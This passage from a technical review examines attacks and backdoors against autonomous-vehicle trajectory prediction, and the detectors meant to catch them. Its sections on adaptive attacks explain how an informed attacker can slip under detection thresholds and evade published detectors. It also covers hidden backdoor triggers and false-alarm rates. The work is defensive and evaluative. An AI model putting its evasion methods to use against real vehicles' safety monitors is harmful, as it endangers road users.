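A developer could do something similar for trajectory prediction by adding a simulated car to recorded scenes and trying many positions and manoeuvres. The results would be hard to interpret because the search would also find harmful manoeuvres in models without a backdoor, which make large errors on adversarial trajectories too. A stronger sign of a backdoor would be one manoeuvre that causes the same false forecast in many unrelated scenes, especially when the car making the manoeuvre is behind the target.

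An attacker can also make the trigger harder to find. Chen, Feng and colleagues added scenes that nearly matched the trigger, such as a single car overtaking, to the training data and paired them with the correct response. For two of their triggers, such scenes then caused failures in at most 13% of runs, compared with 78 to 100% without this step. Someone searching for the trigger would therefore get little sign that they were close. The backdoor in *BadDreamer* was less precise. A yellow bicycle set off the full failure in 31% of tests, which could alert someone who tested the model on many kinds of cyclist.

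### Inputs at run time

The last chance to detect a backdoor is while the car is driving. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) uses driving as its main example of how such a defence is constrained. The defender may have a few clean samples and access to the model's internal calculations, but cannot see the training data, retrain the model or stop for a long computation.

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2025) proposed a run-time defence. Many prediction models compute attention weights, which determine how much each nearby vehicle influences the forecast for the target. The defence removes vehicles with abnormally high weights. The paper reports that this reduced attack success on two datasets and two models, Autobot and Wayformer, without reducing accuracy on clean data.

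The idea suits a trigger car behind the target, since a car there should have little influence. But a car that brakes hard just ahead of the target should have a lot of influence, and removing it could make the forecast dangerously wrong. Such cases are so rare that these errors might barely change average accuracy, so they need a separate test.

More detailed detection figures are available for robot arms. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector for models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. One network learns what the model's internal representation of normal inputs looks like, and another learns how that representation normally changes from layer to layer. The detector raises an alarm if either network finds too large a deviation. Training the detector requires normal runs and access to the model's internals, but no examples of the trigger.

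On tasks that were not in its training data, the detector caught 100%, 83% and 74% of triggered runs for three backdoors, and wrongly flagged 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of normal runs. These results are encouraging because new tasks change the inputs even without an attack, as new streets do for a car. But the detector chooses which layer to monitor only after it has flagged and confirmed a backdoor activation on a familiar task, and in a car that first activation could already cause a crash.

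*BehaviorGuard* (2026) instead monitors a model's actions. It assumes that a backdoor slightly shifts how often the model chooses each action, even when the trigger is absent, so a defender might notice the backdoor before an attack. The method does not yet handle continuous actions, such as steering angles, so it would not handle predicted positions, which are also continuous.

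## Does a detector still work when the attacker knows it?

Most published detection rates for driving come from tests in which the attacker tried to spoil a forecast and ignored the detector. An attacker who knows the detector can look for a trajectory it will miss. Researchers call this an *adaptive attack*, and a test that includes one is an *adaptive evaluation*.

### One more constraint

An adaptive attacker adds one more constraint to the search in the 2022 attack, that the detector must stay silent. Write e(x′) for the forecast error that an altered trajectory x′ causes, s(x′) for the detector's score and b for the alarm threshold. The attacker's problem is then:

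maximise e(x′), subject to the stealth constraints and s(x′) < b

The useful measure against such an attacker is the largest error that the attacker can still cause. The true positive rate (TPR) is not very informative here, because a successful search produces only trajectories that raise no alarm. Lowering b reduces the error by leaving fewer trajectories to choose from, but more normal drivers set off the alarm. Plotting the remaining error against the false positive rate (FPR) shows how much the error falls as false alarms increase.

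On ApolloScape, moving one middle position of a steadily driven car by d metres produces an acceleration variance of 24d². If the variance rule uses a threshold of b, the largest single shift that passes is therefore √(b / 24) metres, and halving that shift requires cutting the threshold to a quarter of its value.

At the left of the plot, where false alarms are rare, the threshold may be too high to restrict the attacker. The limit on jerk already holds a single shift to 0.70 metres, which gives a variance of 11.8, so a threshold above 11.8 has no effect on this attack. The curve starts to fall once the threshold drops below 11.8. The driver who brakes for a red light had a variance of 2.25, and a threshold just high enough to avoid flagging that driver still lets through a shift of 0.31 metres.

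Further right, the curve levels off above the normal error, because a car that drifts sideways at constant acceleration has zero variance in its acceleration and passes at any threshold. The error at which the curve levels off depends on the prediction model. The smooth trajectories that Yin and colleagues generated suggest that it is well above the normal error, although their 120% rise in average displacement error (ADE) also includes rougher trajectories.

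### Ten broken detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors for image classifiers, taken from seven papers, against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Some attackers didn't know the detector existed, some knew its design but not its trained parameters, and some knew both. The attackers who knew both defeated all ten detectors.

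One of the detectors was a network trained to recognise altered images of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. Attacks designed to evade the detector as well succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.26 on the paper's scale.

Another detector flagged images whose internal features were rare in the training data. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the quantity that their attack minimised:

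‖x′ − x‖² + c × [misclassification loss + max(0, s(x′) − m)]

Here s is the rarity score, m is its median over the training images, and c balances the terms. The penalty is zero once the altered image looks more typical than half of the training images.

The detector that held up best ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and raised an alarm if its answers varied. The first adaptive attack on it largely failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner then rewrote the attack to fool many random versions of the classifier at once, and 98% of attempts succeeded. One failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust, because the attack may have been poor.

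Keeping the detector's parameters secret did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute detector on separate data and attacked that. On handwritten digits, 98% of the resulting images also evaded the original detector, though the attack had to change the images 15% more.

### Defences that hide gradients

Most attacks follow the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each input would change the result. A defence can make the gradient useless, for example by rounding numbers or adding randomness, without removing the inputs that cause errors. The attack then fails to find those inputs, and the defence looks stronger than it is.

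Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the other partially. When a defence included a step with no usable gradient, they ran the real step forwards and used a smooth approximation only to compute the gradient.

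They also warned that something is wrong with a test if a one-step attack beats one that takes many steps, if an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, or if allowing much larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

Hiding gradients would probably protect a driving detector even less. An attack on one ApolloScape forecast changes six positions, or twelve numbers, whereas an image has thousands of pixels. In the 2022 study, Zhang and colleagues also tried a search without gradients, using ten candidate trajectories and at most 100 rounds of improvement. It was about as effective as the gradient-based attack.

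### Does a good detector imply a good forecast?

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for image classifiers, the gap in difficulty between detecting an attack and classifying correctly despite it is smaller than it seems.

Suppose a classifier with a detector labels an original image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either gives the right label or raises an alarm. Anyone with this system can build a classifier that gives the right label, with no alarms, for every version within ε/2. If the detector accepts an image x̂, the new classifier uses the original classifier's label. Otherwise, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that the detector accepts and uses that image's label.

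Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of an original image x. The search must find an image, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the original guarantee applies and the label is correct.

The search would take too long to be practical, but researchers can use the theorem to check whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks of a size at which the best known classifier had 30% accuracy. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks.

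*DTP-Attack* points out that a successful attack is harder to define because forecasts are continuous. Tramèr's proof still works if we choose a tolerance τ, such as an ADE of 2 metres, and call any forecast within it correct, because the proof adds up only distances between inputs. A detector that stopped every harmful input shift of up to one metre would give us a forecaster that stayed within tolerance under shifts of up to half a metre.

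The more serious obstacle is that the proof requires one fixed correct answer for each original input. A data manipulation attack meets this requirement because the real car carries on as before. In a driven attack, the car really makes the altered motion, so its future may change too. At two frames a second, shifting the newest position half a metre sideways gives the car a sideways speed of 1 m/s. If it kept that speed, it would be 3.5 metres off its original line three seconds later. The future-state attack from *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) accounts for this by altering the past and future together.

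If two pasts half a metre apart can lead to futures that differ by an average of δ, the new forecaster's error can reach τ + δ. In the example δ is 2.25 metres, so with a tolerance τ of 2 metres the error can reach 4.25 metres. Tramèr's result therefore applies to manipulated data but is much less informative about driven attacks. For manipulated data, the result doesn't count against comparing sensors, because a car with a camera that the attacker can't reach could base its forecast on the camera and so have both a good detector and a good forecast.

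Many attack papers score even driven attacks against the original future, and under that scoring the theorem does apply. We can use it to check the variance rule, which has a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 27%. Tramèr's formula subtracts the missed attacks and the false alarms from 100%, which leaves 61%, and then subtracts the forecasts that were already wrong without an attack. The rule therefore implies a forecaster that withstands half-metre attacks in at most about 61% of cases. With no defence, 46% of deviations stayed below half a lane when shifts could reach one metre, and 73% did when the limit was 0.2 metres. The claim is plausible only because the detector is weak enough that the implied forecaster would not be a breakthrough.

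### Tests of the driving detectors

The 2022 study comes closest to an adaptive test of the variance rule. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker with "full knowledge of the mitigation method". For trajectory smoothing, they explain, this attacker smooths each altered trajectory before making the forecast, so the gradient includes the effect of smoothing. They do not say that the attacker also tried to keep the variance below the alarm threshold. The 88% detection rate suggests the attacker did not, since one with that aim would be unlikely to fail so often.

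Jiao and colleagues optimised their attacks against the prediction model alone. They also tested the detector on unfamiliar attacks, but this doesn't show how it handles an attacker who knows it, because unfamiliar attacks don't necessarily try to evade the detector. An adaptive attack would be easy to set up, since the optimiser could follow the gradient through the feature extractor, the encoder and the final classifier. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors built from neural networks were the easiest to evade, so the contrastive detector's AUROC may not stay high under an adaptive attack.

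The "Adaptive" in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) refers to alarm thresholds that adjust to the traffic, not to attackers who adapt to the detector. Neither this detector nor the earlier CUSUM detector by Guo and colleagues was tested against attacks that take its running sum into account.

CUSUM has an advantage against an informed attacker because it scores the forecast error itself. The attacker can't cause large errors for long without raising the sum, but smaller or brief errors can still go undetected. In the earlier bell-curve example, each error ε adds 2ε − 6 to the sum and the threshold is 6.9. An attacker could hold every error at 2.9 metres, above the normal average of 2 metres, without ever raising the sum. A single error of 6.4 metres would add 6.8, just too little to trigger an alarm, and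 three or four normal forecasts would then bring the sum back to zero.

The attacker could also change the direction of the error instead of its size. GRIP++ has a normal ADE of 1.97 metres on ApolloScape, while the false lane change that caused hard braking needed an average sideways deviation of 1.27 metres. An attack that turned an ordinary lengthwise error into a sideways one could be dangerous without raising the ADE. Running a separate CUSUM on the sideways error would make this attack harder.

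Zhang and colleagues varied the attack's settings when testing PoseGuard, which compares vehicles' feature maps around a single object, but they did not optimise an attack against PoseGuard's score. Their results still show what an informed attacker could do by leaving out the amplification and the correcting network. The share of attacks that both succeed and escape detection is at least the success rate minus the detection rate. For the full attack, this share is at most the share that PoseGuard misses. The table gives these bounds for single-frame attacks at an FPR of 5%.

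| Perception model and data | Full attack: succeeds undetected | Simpler attack: succeeds undetected |
|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | At most 4% | At least 32% |
| V2VNet, simulated | At most 1% | At least 53% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | At most 2% | At least 52% |
| AttFusion, real recordings | At most 20% | At least 49% |

An attacker who knew about PoseGuard would choose the simpler attack. They could probably do even better by training the correcting network with a penalty for PoseGuard's score, but would have to estimate that score because the other vehicles' current feature maps aren't available when the false one must be sent.

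Adaptive tests do exist elsewhere in driving security, such as those that Yu, Li and colleagues ran on PhySense's check of object labels.

### VetTraffic, a detector for road sensors

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* contains the most thorough adaptive test in a related field. Qingzhao Zhang, who also led the work on the 2022 attack, published it in July 2026. Its detector, VetTraffic, protects models that predict traffic speed or flow at fixed road sensors, not the movement of individual vehicles. The attacker falsifies a few sensor readings to fake a traffic jam.

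VetTraffic starts with a forecasting model hardened by training on such attacks. A neural network then gives each sensor a suspicion score, based on how much its reading differs from those of sensors upstream and downstream and how abruptly it changes. The score goes into the forecasting model as an extra input instead of triggering an alarm. It enters through a small adapter that initially has no effect and learns during training to discount suspicious readings. The training attacks pass through the whole system, including the detector.

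In the main test on Californian freeway data, the attack without a defence produced an average error of 41.1 mph on the targeted road. Hardening alone reduced this to about 14.2 mph, and adding VetTraffic reduced it to 11.9 mph. When the attacker also tried to keep the suspicion scores low, the error rose to 13.6 mph.

The paper's conclusion that this attacker "gains little" is true of the system as a whole, where hardening provided most of the protection. But the attacker cut the detector's own contribution by about three-quarters, from 2.3 mph to 0.6 mph.

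The attacks may also have stopped too early. The error rose steadily from 5.1 mph after 10 optimiser steps to 23.8 mph after 80, but the default attack takes only 40. The paper rightly treats the steady rise as evidence against hidden gradients, but it also means the attack had not reached its maximum, so the 40-step results understate the worst case. The paper gives no 80-step result for the hardened model alone, so it is unclear whether the detector still helps at 80 steps.

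VetTraffic flags none of the slowest quarter of clean inputs, but this is a relatively easy test because a long-standing jam shows up at many sensors at once. A harder test would use the first minutes after a crash, when traffic has slowed at only one sensor. The paper acknowledges that a real event could resemble an attack and be flagged by mistake.

This detector relies on a physical link between neighbours that vehicle forecasting lacks, since a car can swerve half a metre without affecting the cars around it. The testing method would transfer more easily because it measures the error that remains after the attacker has accounted for the whole defence.

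### When evasion weakens the attack

Defenders can argue that a detector is useful even if attackers can evade it, as long as evading it forces them to make the attack weaker or slower. The 2022 results give this some support. On ApolloScape, reducing the maximum shift from one metre to 0.2 metres cut the average lengthwise deviation from 6.31 to 1.40 metres and the sideways deviation from 2.49 to 1.31 metres. Sustaining the attack for three seconds, with shifts of up to one metre, cut the sideways deviation to 0.95 metres.

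A modest reduction in deviation can greatly affect planning. In the false lane change, retraining the model to resist attacks reduced the deviation from 1.27 to 0.91 metres. The predicted paths still crossed, but the braking needed fell from 12 to 6 m/s².

Forcing attackers to make larger changes is a better defence in driving than in image recognition. The best detector that Carlini and Wagner tested forced attackers to change small colour photographs five times as much, but people still couldn't see the changes. A car that has to move five times as far may leave its lane. Other drivers would notice, and a forecast of a lane change would then be correct.

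But a detector weakens only the attacks it constrains, and a limit on variance might barely constrain the hidden lane change from 2022, which was smooth for most of the manoeuvre. To show that a detector weakens attacks enough, a defender would have to identify the forecast error at which the planner brakes dangerously or misses a real lane change. The defender would then have to accept the FPR at which the remaining error drops below that level. If the curve of remaining error against FPR flattens out above that level, no threshold gives enough protection.

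## How many false alarms would a detector cause on the road?

A false positive rate (FPR) measures false alarms per test, and a car on the road would run many tests. If it tracked ten vehicles and checked each one's latest motion every three seconds, it would run 1,200 tests an hour for each vehicle, or 12,000 in all. The 2022 variance rule, which flagged 27% of normal trajectories, would raise 3,240 false alarms an hour, almost one a second. A detector with an FPR of 5% would raise 600, or one every six seconds.

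### Why almost every alarm would be false

Let π be the share of tests in which the input is an attack. In N tests there are π × N attacks, of which the detector flags π × N × TPR. It also flags (1 − π) × N × FPR normal inputs. Precision is the share of all these alarms that are real attacks, so N cancels out:

Precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If one test in a million is an attack, the variance rule's TPR of 88% and FPR of 27% give a precision of about 0.0003%, or one real attack in roughly 300,000 alarms. This assumed attack rate is probably far too high to be realistic, since the car would be attacked about every 83 hours, or once a fortnight for someone who drives six hours a day.

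When attacks are this rare, precision is close to π × TPR / FPR. An attack is therefore only 0.88 / 0.27 ≈ 3.3 times as likely after an alarm from the variance rule as before it. Catching every attack at the same FPR would raise that factor to 3.7, while cutting the FPR to a tenth of its current value would raise it to 33.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other detectors, assuming that their published rates would hold on the road. The FPRs for the autoencoder and the contrastive detector are the estimates derived earlier for any-direction attacks on Argoverse 1.

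| Detector | TPR | FPR | False alarms an hour | Alarms per real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance rule | 88% | 27% | 3,240 | 307,000 |
| Autoencoder | 80% | about 22% | 2,640 | 275,000 |
| Contrastive detector | 80% | about 6% | 720 | 75,000 |
| PoseGuard, simulated traffic | 58–84% | 5% | 600 | 60,000–86,000 |

The argument comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that attacks make up 2 in 100,000 records. Even if a detector catches every attack record, an FPR of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%, and an FPR of 1 in 1,000 gives about 2%. Axelsson cited studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills, and expected that most operators would lose faith in a detector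 by the time half its alarms were false.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that cybersecurity researchers still have no clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate. For a car, we can work backwards from a tolerable number of false alarms. One per 1,000 hours means one in 12 million tests, an FPR of about 8 in 100 million. The variance rule's FPR is more than three million times higher. A threshold strict enough to reach the lower rate would also miss more attacks or take longer to detect them.

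This target is modest for a fleet. Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is about 13.6 million hours, so a detector that met the target would have raised about 13,600 false alarms. Over the same distance, Waymo's cars were in roughly 180 crashes that injured someone.

Even if the detector met the target, its precision would depend on how often attacks occur. If it still caught 88% of attacks, 91% of its alarms would be real at one attack per million tests, but only about 1% at one attack per billion.

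### How much driving would prove it?

A detector that raises no false alarms in a short test may still have an FPR that is far too high. If the true FPR is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarm in n normal tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the FPR is below p, we need this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

n ≈ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

Demonstrating a rate of one false alarm in 12 million tests requires about 36 million tests, or 3,000 hours of driving, without a false alarm. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 57 million tests, or 4,700 hours.

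The public datasets are tiny by comparison. Guo and colleagues report that ApolloScape has about 50 minutes of annotated trajectories and NGSIM has 45 minutes of recordings. The table shows what a perfect result would establish, assuming ten vehicles at a time for the full 50 minutes.

| Normal tests without a false alarm | Highest FPR still plausible | False alarms an hour at that FPR |
|---|---|---|
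| 100, the number of scenes per dataset in the 2022 study | 3% | 350 |
| 2,500, the number in the study by Guo and colleagues | 0.12% | 14 |
| 10,000, from 50 minutes of ApolloScape | 0.03% | 3.6 |
| 36 million, from 3,000 hours | 0.000008% | 0.001 |

The 2022 study therefore could not have shown a false alarm rate below about 350 an hour, even for a flawless detector. A recording with a hundred vehicles in view would provide tests ten times as fast, but they would all come from the same few minutes of traffic on one road.

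A company with a fleet could collect the data easily. Waymo reports more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). If rides average 15 minutes, its cars together carry passengers for a total of 3,000 hours about every four hours. Nobody would have to label the recordings, because if attacks are very rare, almost any alarm can be counted as false.

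Four hours of traffic include little of the weather, roadworks and odd behaviour that a car meets in a year. The result would also apply only to the software that produced it. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its past crash rates. The same applies to a detector, because a new tracker changes the noise in every measured position and therefore the FPR at a given threshold.

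### What would reduce the number of alarms?

Successive tests of the same vehicle are not independent. A car that weaves because its driver is looking for an address will probably fail several tests in a row, which a passenger would notice as one alarm. If each episode lasted five tests, the variance rule's 3,240 flagged tests an hour would produce 648 separate alarms.

Axelsson similarly counted ten records as one event. At a given FPR, this cut false alarms to a tenth but left precision unchanged, because it reduced the number of attacked units by the same factor. Grouping could help more in driving, where a three-second attack may span only one test while non-malicious weaving spans many.

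Correlation also affects the test data. The figure of 36 million tests assumes that the tests are independent, while the figure of 3,000 hours assumes only that separate episodes are independent. Engineers should therefore report false alarms per hour, which also lets them compare detectors that run at different speeds.

A car could also ignore vehicles that don't affect its plan, as PoseGuard is designed to do. If only two of the ten matter, false alarms fall to 648 an hour for the variance rule and 120 for a detector with an FPR of 5%. Ignoring the rest does little harm when an attack makes a vehicle seem to cut in, because the false forecast puts that vehicle close to the planned path. But an attack that hides a lane change makes a dangerous vehicle look irrelevant, so a filter based on predicted paths could discard the vehicle that the detector needs to check.

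Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms the most. If a detector has an FPR of 5% and its tests are independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. This cuts the 600 false alarms an hour to 1.5. But if one false alarm makes the next one 80% likely, the probability is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2%, and the car still gets 384 an hour. The rule also needs nine seconds of suspicious motion, so it would miss a three-second attack.

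An alarm could instead require two different detectors to flag the same input. With the variance rule and an independent detector that has an FPR of 5%, this would happen for 1.35% of normal inputs, or 162 an hour. The detectors would probably not be independent, though, since a driver who swerves around a pothole changes acceleration abruptly and also moves in a way that a model of normal driving reconstructs poorly.

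Even with generous assumptions, these measures do not meet the target. Requiring three independent alarms in a row, with an FPR of 5% and only two relevant vehicles, still gives 0.3 false alarms an hour, which is 300 times the target.

### What would make them worse?

The example favors the detector by assuming that it tests each vehicle only once every three seconds. A car that tested all ten vehicles at every frame, ten times a second, would run 360,000 tests an hour. Most would repeat the evidence from the previous test, so false alarms would rise less than thirtyfold, but noise in each new frame could still push a score over the threshold. Tracking twenty vehicles instead of ten would also double the number of tests.

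An hourly average also doesn't show when the alarms occur. The results from Zhang and colleagues suggested that false alarms will probably cluster at junctions and stop lines, where forecasts are already poor. Suppose a detector raises 12 false alarms an hour, and half of them occur in the three minutes of each hour that the car spends at difficult junctions. The detector would then raise one every 30 seconds at those junctions and one every nine and a half minutes elsewhere.

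Emergencies are probably even worse. When drivers brake hard or swerve because of a crash, debris or a child in the road, their motion is both unusual and important to forecast correctly. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux* recommends that security researchers analyse false positives as thoroughly as true positives. For driving, that would mean reporting what was happening around the car at each false alarm, which the detector papers rarely do.

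Police can also drive strangely on purpose. In a traffic break, a patrol car typically weaves across freeway lanes to slow the vehicles behind it. Sataua reports that a Waymo tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars during a traffic break in San Francisco. The incident helped lead the state to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Nothing in the report points to an attack or a fault in trajectory prediction. But a detector of unusual motion could easily flag a weaving patrol car, and treating the car's movements as false would be a serious mistake.

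### How often do attacks occur?

The share of one in a million is invented, because nobody has measured the real one. A limited search found no recorded attack on a trajectory prediction model outside research. *Incident 159* in the AI Incident Database is an example of a record of an attack on a driving system. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that crafted inputs could mislead the lane recognition in Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla questioned whether this was practical on real roads, and the database has since downgraded the entry from an incident to an issue.

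Researchers have seldom tested attacks on trajectory prediction in a complete driving system. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a literature review, found only one attack on prediction and planning that had been tested this way.

Broader counts of attacks on machine learning can mislead because they may include academic research. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites 89 "real-world" attack scenarios from the AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. But *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which examined cases mainly from ATLAS, has a separate category for attacks that academics carried out without malice, some of them against real products. It is often unclear who else would want to carry out such attacks.

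Criminals usually have easier options than attacks optimised against a model. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), argue from evidence in industry that actual attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), note that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers. Someone who wants a robotaxi to brake can pull out in front of it. Fortune reported in August 2026 that a prankster in San Francisco had got 50 Waymo cars ordered to the same street, which required no knowledge of their software.

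Waymo's mileage seems to support the view that attacks are very rare. If no attack occurred in 271.3 million miles, the formula used for false alarms gives a 95% upper limit on the attack rate of 3 / 271.3 million miles, or about one attack per 90 million miles. At 20 mph and 12,000 tests an hour, that is one attack in 54 billion tests. At that attack rate, even a detector that met the target of one false alarm per 1,000 hours would raise about 5,000 false alarms for each real attack.

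That limit assumes that somebody notices and reports every attack. If only a fraction q are noticed and reported, the limit becomes 3 / (q × miles). If q is one in a thousand, Waymo's cars could have met 3,000 attacks. We would expect to hear of three of them, but there would still be a 5% chance of hearing of none.

q is probably low. A successful driven attack may cause only a hard brake, after which the other car drives on. Waymo's crash figures come from reports to the federal road safety agency, and the comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle. It would therefore leave out a sudden stop without contact, as well as a crash between two other cars that braked behind the Waymo.

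If the car behind did hit the Waymo, the crash would probably be recorded as a front-to-rear collision. Waymo's data contain 88 of these with a reported injury, 48% fewer than the benchmark for human drivers, whereas injury crashes at intersections were 96% fewer. The reduction may be smaller for front-to-rear collisions because a careful car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. There is no sign that an attack caused any of the 88, but the category couldn't show this because it doesn't record why the front car braked.

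The average attack rate over past miles is also a poor forecast, since an attacker can choose when and where to act. Suppose someone follows one robotaxi and attacks it once a minute. Of the 12,000 tests that car runs in an hour, 60 would be attacks, or 0.5%. The variance rule's precision would rise to only 1.6%, but nearly every alarm from a detector that met the target would be real. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that optimised attacks are worth preparing for, even though they are rare now, because they could do great harm.

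A company could estimate how often attacks happen by running a detector on stored recordings, where a false alarm wouldn't make a car brake. Over all of Waymo's miles, the variance rule would produce about 44 billion alarms, far too many to review. A detector that met the target would produce about 13,600, which people could review in about 1,100 hours at five minutes each. Reviewers couldn't tell from a single recording whether a driver meant to mislead the car, but they might notice one vehicle making the same odd movement beside several robotaxis.

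## What should the car do when the detector fires?

An alarm improves safety only if the car drives differently in response. The car could smooth the suspicious trajectory, switch to a simpler forecast, leave more room, slow down, stop or call a remote operator. At published false positive rates, almost every alarm on the road would be false, so the drawbacks of responding would occur far more often than the benefits.

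### The options and their costs

Smoothing is the mildest response. The car averages out the flagged vehicle's recorded positions and runs the prediction model on the result. If the alarm was false, smoothing makes the forecast somewhat less accurate.

The car can also rely less on the neural network and more on simple physics. Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025), in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, tested a planner that weighs two estimates of the risk from other traffic:

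Risk = ω × (risk from the neural forecast) + (1 − ω) × (risk from the simple forecast)

The simple forecast assumes that every vehicle keeps its current speed and rate of steering. The weight ω is close to 1 when recent neural forecasts have been accurate, and falls towards 0 as their errors grow. In closed-loop simulations with no attackers, this weighting reduced crashes from 1.74 to 1.06 per run, and the car made as much progress as before.

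This fallback has weaknesses against an attack. Ullrich and colleagues average the forecast error over all nearby vehicles, so one attacked vehicle among twenty would hardly change ω. The simple forecast also depends on a vehicle's latest movement, which the attacker controls. Using the fallback after a false alarm can be dangerous too. The 2022 variance rule tends to flag drivers who brake for a red light. If such a driver slows from 50 km/h at 3 m/s², a constant-speed forecast puts the vehicle 13.5 metres too far ahead after three seconds.

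With wider safety margins, the car can keep clear of both predicted paths instead of choosing between forecasts. But two cars 1.7 metres wide, each centred in adjacent lanes 3.7 metres wide, are only 2 metres apart, so with a margin larger than that the car could not drive alongside another car in the next lane.

Slowing down gives the car more time whatever the other vehicle does. The fallback in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is to follow the lane at reduced speed. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the braking distance at 6 m/s² from 16 to 10 metres. One false alarm delays the passenger by a second or two, but a detector that raises one every six seconds would keep the car slow for the whole trip.

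Stopping is riskier. Mogg (2026) reported in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* that hard braking had injured test drivers at Waymo and Zoox. Schumann and colleagues note that early self-driving cars were often so cautious that other drivers ran into them from behind. An emergency stop may also be the least carefully checked manoeuvre a car makes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes driving software that verifies each recovery path before following it and brakes if none passes, but the braking doesn't have to pass that check.

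A remote operator is usually too slow. In one version of the future-state attack, the altered trajectory leads to a collision while the model predicts none. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* reports that this happened with at least 70% of these trajectories, and that the model was still wrong 1.2 seconds before the possible collision. A person could hardly look at the video and understand the scene in that time. False alarms would also take up a lot of operator time. If a car raised 600 an hour and each took ten seconds to check, operators would spend 100 minutes on that car for every hour it drove.

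When the suspicious data came by radio from another vehicle, the car can take the less drastic step of ignoring that vehicle's messages and using its own sensors. If the alarm was false, the car loses only the view into its blind spots that those messages provided.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, warn that a fallback can create new hazards if nobody has checked that it is safe at that moment. Their example is a delivery drone that loses its vision system and lands on a road. Their controller therefore plans two paths at every step, one for normal operation and one that reaches a safe state without the unreliable component. It changes the normal path only as much as needed to keep the second one available. A car could similarly make sure that it always has a way to slow down that doesn't depend on any single forecast,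 but it would then drive slightly more cautiously even when the detector hasn't fired.

### When braking is what the attacker wants

In the false lane change from 2022, the attacker wanted to make the self-driving car brake hard. If the car brakes hard whenever its detector fires, the attacker succeeds even when the attack is detected.

The detector would make the attacker's job easier. An attacker has to compute a trajectory and follow it closely to fool the prediction model, but anyone can set off the variance rule by driving beside the car and repeatedly tapping the accelerator and brake. This needs no knowledge of the model, and it leaves the attacker less exposed than pulling out in front of the car.

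Braking is the right response to the opposite attack, in which a vehicle hides a real lane change. Most detectors can't tell the two attacks apart, because their score measures how unusual the motion is, not which way the forecast is wrong. This favours a response that is tolerable in both cases, such as easing off the accelerator while planning for the other vehicle to either stay in its lane or cut in.

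### Smoothing only the flagged trajectories

Zhang and colleagues tested trajectory smoothing against driven attacks, with and without a detector. Smoothing every trajectory before making the forecast reduced the error under attack by 13% but increased the error in normal traffic by 28%, because the model had been trained on unsmoothed data. Smoothing only the trajectories that the variance rule flagged reduced the error under attack by 12% and increased the error in normal traffic by 6%.

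The rule's true positive rate of 88% and false positive rate of 27% explain most of this, since 88% of a 13% improvement is 11.4% and 27% of a 28% loss is 7.6%. Even a poor detector can therefore greatly reduce the loss a response causes, though it can't make the response stronger. An attack that keeps 88% of its effect may still cause hard braking.

Cao, Xu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AdvDO, retested the combination on AgentFormer with nuScenes data in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022). Under their own attack, with shifts of up to half a metre, smoothing the flagged trajectories reduced the average displacement error (ADE) from 5.09 to 4.45 metres, or 13%. Without an attack, the ADE rose from 1.86 to 2.08 metres, or 12%, twice the percentage increase in the original test. Under the 2022 attack, which also limits acceleration, the ADE fell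 only from 2.62 to 2.58 metres.

### Training the model on attacks

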